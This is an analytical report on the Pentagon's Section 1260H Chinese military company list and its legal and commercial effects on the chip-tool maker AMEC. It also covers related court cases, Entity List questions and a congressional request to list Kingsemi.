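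The other two grounds were indirect affiliation with SASTIND and with the PLA. The Pentagon cited a Chinese government table of approvals for drug studies, and said WuXi had won approval to run studies with universities under SASTIND and with a PLA hospital. But the table lists WuXi or its subsidiaries only as a "third-party laboratory". Other companies, mostly global drugmakers, had applied for the approvals. Boasberg wrote that the Pentagon's logic would also make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, because the same table lists it as an applicant for a study at a hospital tied to one of those universities.

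AMEC probably could not have won this way. Its published arguments do not deny that it received the 2019 award, and if the Pentagon described the award correctly, the Pentagon's evidence was thin but not wrong. Courts accept thin evidence much more readily than factual errors. AMEC's point about its American leadership would not have added much either. Most of WuXi's directors and executive managers are US citizens, but Boasberg mentioned this only as background and did not rely on it when he found WuXi's listing probably unlawful.

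A preliminary injunction also requires harm that a later judgment cannot repair. WuXi earned about 70 percent of its 2025 revenue from US customers, and it had sworn statements about canceled projects and a supplier that had suspended shipments. AMEC publicly described no comparable harm, so it might have had to stay on the list until a final judgment even with a good legal case.

The Pentagon took WuXi off the list on November 9, 2026. The removal was "without prejudice to relisting" on additional grounds, according to the notice quoted in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026). Boasberg had also said that the Pentagon could list WuXi again if it described the evidence accurately and explained why it met the legal test.

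### The contributor test applied to AMEC's award

No court has applied the contributor test to AMEC's award, so the answers in this table are inferences from the rulings on other companies. They assume that the award is the Pentagon's only evidence.

| Question | Law in January 2024 | Law since December 23, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does AMEC meet one of the specific grounds? | Arguable; the Pentagon would need evidence of what the award brought AMEC | Yes for a "Single Champion" title; arguable for other awards |
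| Does AMEC contribute to China's defense industrial base? | The award alone does not show it | The award alone does not show it |
| Could the Pentagon avoid the contributor test? | Only by showing a tie to the Chinese military | Yes, by showing affiliation with MIIT or ownership by SASAC |

Under the old law, the Pentagon might have won on the first question by citing an article like the one it used against DJI. It would probably have lost on the second, unless it had classified reasons or persuaded a court that contribution is not a separate requirement.

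The amended law makes the first question much easier for the Pentagon but seems to leave the second as hard as before. In its published reasons for listing Autel Robotics and JA Solar, the Pentagon calls each company a contributor "because" it received assistance through a title, and gives no separate reason for thinking that it contributes anything to the defense industry. Unless the Pentagon's internal reports contain more, both companies could use DJI's argument, and so could AMEC if the Pentagon listed it again in the same way.

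The Pentagon would therefore do better to skip the contributor test and say that AMEC is affiliated with MIIT. It did this with AMEC's customer CXMT, whose entry cites only affiliations with MIIT and SASAC. But one award from 2019 is weak evidence of a "close" association, and Boasberg questioned whether the law covers "indirect affiliation". CXMT sued on August 28, 2026. In *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), the Shanghai compliance lawyer Mark Shi says the case will test whether broad ties to MIIT or SASAC are enough.

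AMEC's shareholders may now be a bigger legal risk than its award. State-owned investors hold about a quarter of the company, and the Pentagon already lists SMIC and YMTC as indirectly owned by SASAC. To list AMEC on the same ground, the Pentagon would have to trace those holdings to SASAC, a national body, and the largest holder is a Shanghai investment company. AMEC reports no controlling shareholder, so it could also cite the district court's 2025 decision in DJI's case, which, as Boasberg quotes it, requires "some level of control" before a shareholding counts as ownership.

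### What a win would have brought

Hesai won its appeal but stayed on the list because the court ordered a remand without vacatur, meaning it sent the decision back to the Pentagon to be redone but left it in force in the meantime. The court had done the same in the terrorism cases, out of concern for foreign policy and national security. DJI also stayed listed while its case went back to the district judge. Both companies were on the June 2026 list too, so they would have stayed listed even if the courts had canceled the older listings. No later decision in either case has been found.

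Courts can grant narrower relief in the meantime, as a judge did in July 2026 when he or she gave Alibaba a temporary reprieve from the lobbying restriction. Of the companies that received rulings in August, only WuXi has come off the list, after showing both that the Pentagon had misread its evidence and that it was losing customers. AMEC was removed four months after it sued and didn't have to prove either point.

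## What a military-company listing does to a chip-tool maker

A Pentagon listing under Section 1260H does little direct harm to a company like AMEC, which sells mainly to Chinese chip factories. AMEC's revenue grew faster in 2024, when it was listed, than in 2025, when it was not. The Commerce Department's Entity List is more dangerous to a tool maker because it can cut off the supply of parts. Some news reports put AMEC on that list too, apparently in error.

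### What a listing can reach

The Pentagon buys few plasma etchers, so the bans on its purchases would cost AMEC almost nothing in direct sales.

The 2027 product ban probably would not apply to chips made with AMEC's machines either, because an etcher stays in the factory. The ban also covers services, but that probably would not change the result, because the chipmaker does the etching and any maintenance AMEC provides is a service to the factory.

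The ban's exception for components also suggests that the ban doesn't cover chips made with a listed company's tools. If the Pentagon buys a laptop containing a memory chip from CXMT, a listed company, the exception seems to allow it. It would be strange for Congress to allow that chip but ban another company's chip because a listed company's machine had etched it. To enforce such a ban, the Pentagon would also have to find out which machines were in every factory that supplied it, including the 3-nanometer lines outside China where AMEC reports selling etchers.

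AMEC complained of a "significantly detrimental impact" on its reputation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *China chip maker AMEC reportedly suing US over blacklist* (2024).

Chinese chip factories have little reason to avoid AMEC over the listing, since several of its customers are on the list themselves. A chipmaker outside China might hesitate to buy from AMEC, and an American parts supplier might delay or refuse an order, though AMEC has not publicly named one that did.

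The listing may not have worried investors much. After the removal, one analyst kept the existing "buy" rating and profit forecast (Yicai Global, *AMEC (688012)*, 2024), which suggests that the listing had not affected either much. A company listed now would have slightly more to worry about, because it might also end up on the Treasury list.

### AMEC's sales before, during and after the listing

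AMEC was on the Section 1260H list for almost all of 2024.

| Period | On the list? | Revenue (RMB billion) | Growth on a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | No | About 6.26 | Not compared here |
| 2024 | Yes, from January 31 to mid-December | About 9.07 | About 45% |
| 2025 | No | 12.385 | 36.6% |
| First half of 2026 | No | 6.69 | 34.9% |

The 2024 revenue can be calculated from AMEC's reported growth in 2025, and the 2023 revenue from the growth rate in the analyst's forecast. These figures show that sales did not collapse. The removal is also unlikely to have set off a boom, since growth slowed afterward.

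The revenue figures cannot show that the listing did no harm. Tool makers often book a sale only after the customer has installed and accepted the machine, so some of the 2024 revenue probably came from orders placed before the listing. Orders would be a better measure, but a fair comparison would need figures for new orders in all three years, split between China and other countries. The split matters because a damaged reputation would be most likely to hurt foreign sales, which total revenue does not show separately.

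Demand in China was also rising for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon's list. US export controls make it harder for Chinese factories to buy American tools, which gives them a reason to buy from AMEC. China Daily reports that three Chinese companies were among the world's top 20 chip-equipment makers in 2025, up from one in 2022, and AMEC was new to the ranking. AMEC could have lost some foreign business because of a listing while its total sales kept climbing.

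AMEC's growth in 2024 is weak evidence that its listing as a Chinese military company was harmless, because a chip-tool maker can sell well even under a much harsher measure. The Commerce Department put AMEC's rival Naura on the Entity List in December 2024, yet Naura ranked fifth in the world for 2025, with estimated revenue of 46.8 to 52 billion yuan.

The documented changes to AMEC's supplies in 2024 come from export rules. Shilov reports in *U.S. gov't removes China's chip toolmaker AMEC from the list* that two US citizens, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, resigned from key technical roles at AMEC that September. He attributes this to US restrictions on citizens helping China's chip industry. AMEC said they resigned for personal reasons and would stay at the company in other roles. The other change was the loss of a special export status, which may explain a widespread mistake about AMEC.

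### AMEC and the Entity List

When the Pentagon removed AMEC from its list of Chinese military companies in December 2024, Shilov wrote that the company was still on the Entity List and that its suppliers therefore needed export licenses. TechRadar's *US government removes Chinese chip giant AMEC from major blacklist* repeated the claim.

The official record does not support claims that AMEC was added to the Entity List in December 2024. On December 2, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, added 140 entities, many of them Chinese makers of chip equipment. Its *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) does not list AMEC among the additions. The analyst quoted by Yicai Global also noted at the time that AMEC had not been added.

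AMEC appears elsewhere in the same document because the bureau removed it from the Validated End-User program. That program lets approved foreign companies receive certain US goods without their suppliers needing individual licenses. The bureau noted that AMEC had also asked to leave, but did not give the company's reasons. A reporter could easily have confused losing this status with being added to the Entity List, though neither article gives a source for its claim.

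For ten months of 2024, the Pentagon listed AMEC as a Chinese military company while the US government still had it on a list of approved buyers. The Pentagon sits on the committee that runs the approved-buyer program, so the two decisions seem inconsistent. This does not prove that the Pentagon was wrong to list AMEC, since an old approval can stay in place after the facts behind it change.

AMEC still appears to be off the Entity List in late 2026. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that Commerce made no additions between October 2025 and June 26, 2026. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, reported that the seven companies added on November 24, 2026, were all in Southeast Asia. There is no sign that AMEC was added in the remaining months, or that a newer US measure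 on chip tools names it.

AMEC's position may be less secure than this suggests. Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others to the Entity List. The administration had held back their names to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. AMEC could be one of the unnamed companies, though there is no evidence that it is.

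### What the Entity List would do to a tool maker

Suppliers need a license to send any item covered by US export rules to Naura and several other tool makers added in December 2024, and the bureau refuses these licenses by default. This can cut a tool maker off from parts, materials and software.

The Entity List also suits concerns about tool makers better. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that a company is or might become involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. They do not have to show that a Chinese ministry or the military owns the company or is affiliated with it. The bureau said it added Naura and the others because they helped develop or produce chips for military use.

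AMEC sells similar machines, and some of its reported customers are on US lists. The bureau did not explain why it left AMEC out. AMEC's American leadership probably does not fully explain the omission, because in 2024 the bureau added the Shanghai unit of ACM Research, a tool maker based in California.

Getting off the Entity List is also harder, because the committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The Pentagon has a seat on the committee, so it could block a company's removal from the Entity List even after taking that company off its own list.

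The Entity List also has gaps. Its strictest version extends the license requirement to some equipment made abroad, and the bureau applied that version to SMIC but not to Naura. A foreign supplier whose parts fall outside US export rules could therefore still sell to Naura. In September 2025, Commerce tried to close another gap by extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. After President Trump met President Xi in October, it suspended that rule for a year. The rule would not clearly have covered AMEC, whose largest shareholder holds under 14 percent.

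### The chip companies the Pentagon does list

The June 2026 Section 1260H list includes China's best-known chipmakers:

| Company | Main business | Pentagon's stated grounds | Entity List |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMIC | Making chips designed by other firms | Indirectly owned by SASAC | Since December 2020 |
| YMTC | Flash memory | Indirectly owned by SASAC; indirectly affiliated with MIIT and SASTIND | Since December 2022 |
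| CXMT | Working memory for computers and phones | Directly affiliated with MIIT; indirectly affiliated with SASAC and MIIT | Approved but unpublished in June 2026 |

TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) counts 188 entities on the list. It names Innolight, which makes optical parts for data centers, among the important semiconductor and electronics firms. The Pentagon cites Innolight's indirect ownership by SASAC and direct affiliation with MIIT.

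In all four cases, the published grounds concern the company's ties to the state. The Pentagon does not cite military uses of the companies' products or call any of the four a military-civil fusion contributor. A tool maker's sales to SMIC or YMTC would therefore be a new kind of reason for listing a company in the chip industry.

The Federal Register notice lists no stand-alone tool maker. The closest match is China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state group that the Pentagon describes as affiliated with the PLA. One CETC unit, Beijing Zhongke Xin, makes chip equipment, and Commerce added it to the Entity List in December 2024. The Pentagon lists CETC and three of its research institutes but not this unit. The purchasing bans also cover companies that a listed firm controls, so they should still apply to the unit.

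In February 2026, the Pentagon published an updated list of Chinese military companies and immediately withdrew it without explanation. According to WilmerHale, that version appeared to have removed two memory makers, YMTC and CXMT. The Pentagon kept both on the list it published in June, a few weeks after Trump and Xi met in Beijing. WilmerHale found the two versions otherwise substantially similar.

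The reversal could have been a clerical error, a change of mind about the evidence or a decision about trade policy. Whatever the reason, the reversal fits poorly with the Pentagon's statement to a court in May that it had "substantial" evidence against YMTC.

YMTC had sued on December 5, 2025, after trying for more than ten months to engage with the Pentagon through outside lawyers, according to Caixin. The case has no known outcome. Like Hesai, YMTC might win on the lack of warning and still stay on the list.

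### The request to list Kingsemi

On December 18, 2025, nine chairmen of congressional committees and subcommittees asked the Pentagon to list a group of Chinese companies (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). The group included Kingsemi, a chip-tool maker, but not AMEC. Kingsemi's "track" machines coat wafers with light-sensitive material and develop the pattern after a lithography machine has exposed it.

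The lawmakers call all of the companies military-civil fusion contributors but do not say which ground Kingsemi meets. They offer two pieces of evidence.

First, Kingsemi markets its machines for making chips at 28 nanometers and below. This shows that Kingsemi matters to China's effort to build its own lithography equipment, but not that it is tied to the military or to any ministry named in the law. At most, it would support the Pentagon's catch-all ground.

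The second is that Kingsemi directly supplies the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, which the lawmakers describe as jointly supervised by the education ministry and SASTIND. This is closer to the law's wording on affiliation with SASTIND, but selling to a university falls far short of a "close" association with one of its supervisors. The lawmakers cite a commercial database, WireScreen, and do not say what Kingsemi sold, when or for what purpose. A coating machine used in a teaching laboratory would be much weaker evidence than one used in a weapons program.

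Judge Boasberg's doubts about "indirect affiliation" in the WuXi AppTec case would make this evidence still harder to use, even if Kingsemi's sale is real.

The lawmakers also do not address whether Kingsemi operates directly or indirectly in the United States, which is a requirement for listing. In June 2026 the Pentagon removed ten entities from the list because they did not meet this requirement, according to WilmerHale.

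Even a successful listing would change little for Kingsemi. It would bar Pentagon purchases that are unlikely to happen, make it harder for the company to hire American lobbyists and perhaps scare off some foreign partners. Commerce already restricted exports to Kingsemi in December 2024 by putting it on the Entity List with a presumption of denial for license applications. The letter does not mention that Entity List entry. If officials wanted to restrict Kingsemi further, extending the license requirement to more foreign-made parts would do more than adding the company to the Pentagon's list.

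In June 2026 the Pentagon listed at least five companies from the letter, including WuXi, the robot maker Unitree and the display maker BOE. It did not list Kingsemi or the other two companies in the letter's semiconductor section, the circuit-board maker Shennan Circuits and the chipmaker Hua Hong. One of the points against Hua Hong was an investment from Big Fund II, which also owns part of AMEC.

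### Whether the Pentagon should list tool makers

The argument for listing toolmakers is that a chipmaker cannot produce advanced chips for anyone, including the military, without etchers, coating machines and other equipment. If SMIC and YMTC belong on the list, it seems inconsistent to leave off the companies that equip them. A listing also affects companies that export controls do not, such as a foreign chipmaker deciding whose tools to buy. Congress keeps attaching new restrictions to the list, so a listing that has little effect today may have more later.

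Many factories that could supply an army mostly make chips for phones, cars and computers. A toolmaker is one step further removed from the army, and it may not know where the chips go. The law also doesn't list sales to a listed chipmaker as a specific ground, so a listing based on customers alone would probably be challenged in court.

Listings also have drawbacks for the United States. On June 22, 2026, China barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten US entities, including L3Harris Maritime Services and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson tied the move to the expanded military-company list. Listing one more tool maker might not provoke a similar response, but it would bring the United States little benefit.

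The case against listing a tool maker seems stronger when its customers are the only evidence. If the aim is to slow Chinese chip factories, restricting the parts that go into their tools is more direct. A listing makes more sense for a tool maker with its own documented military ties. CETC's equipment unit is the most obvious candidate, but the Pentagon would have to show that it operates in the United States before listing it by name.
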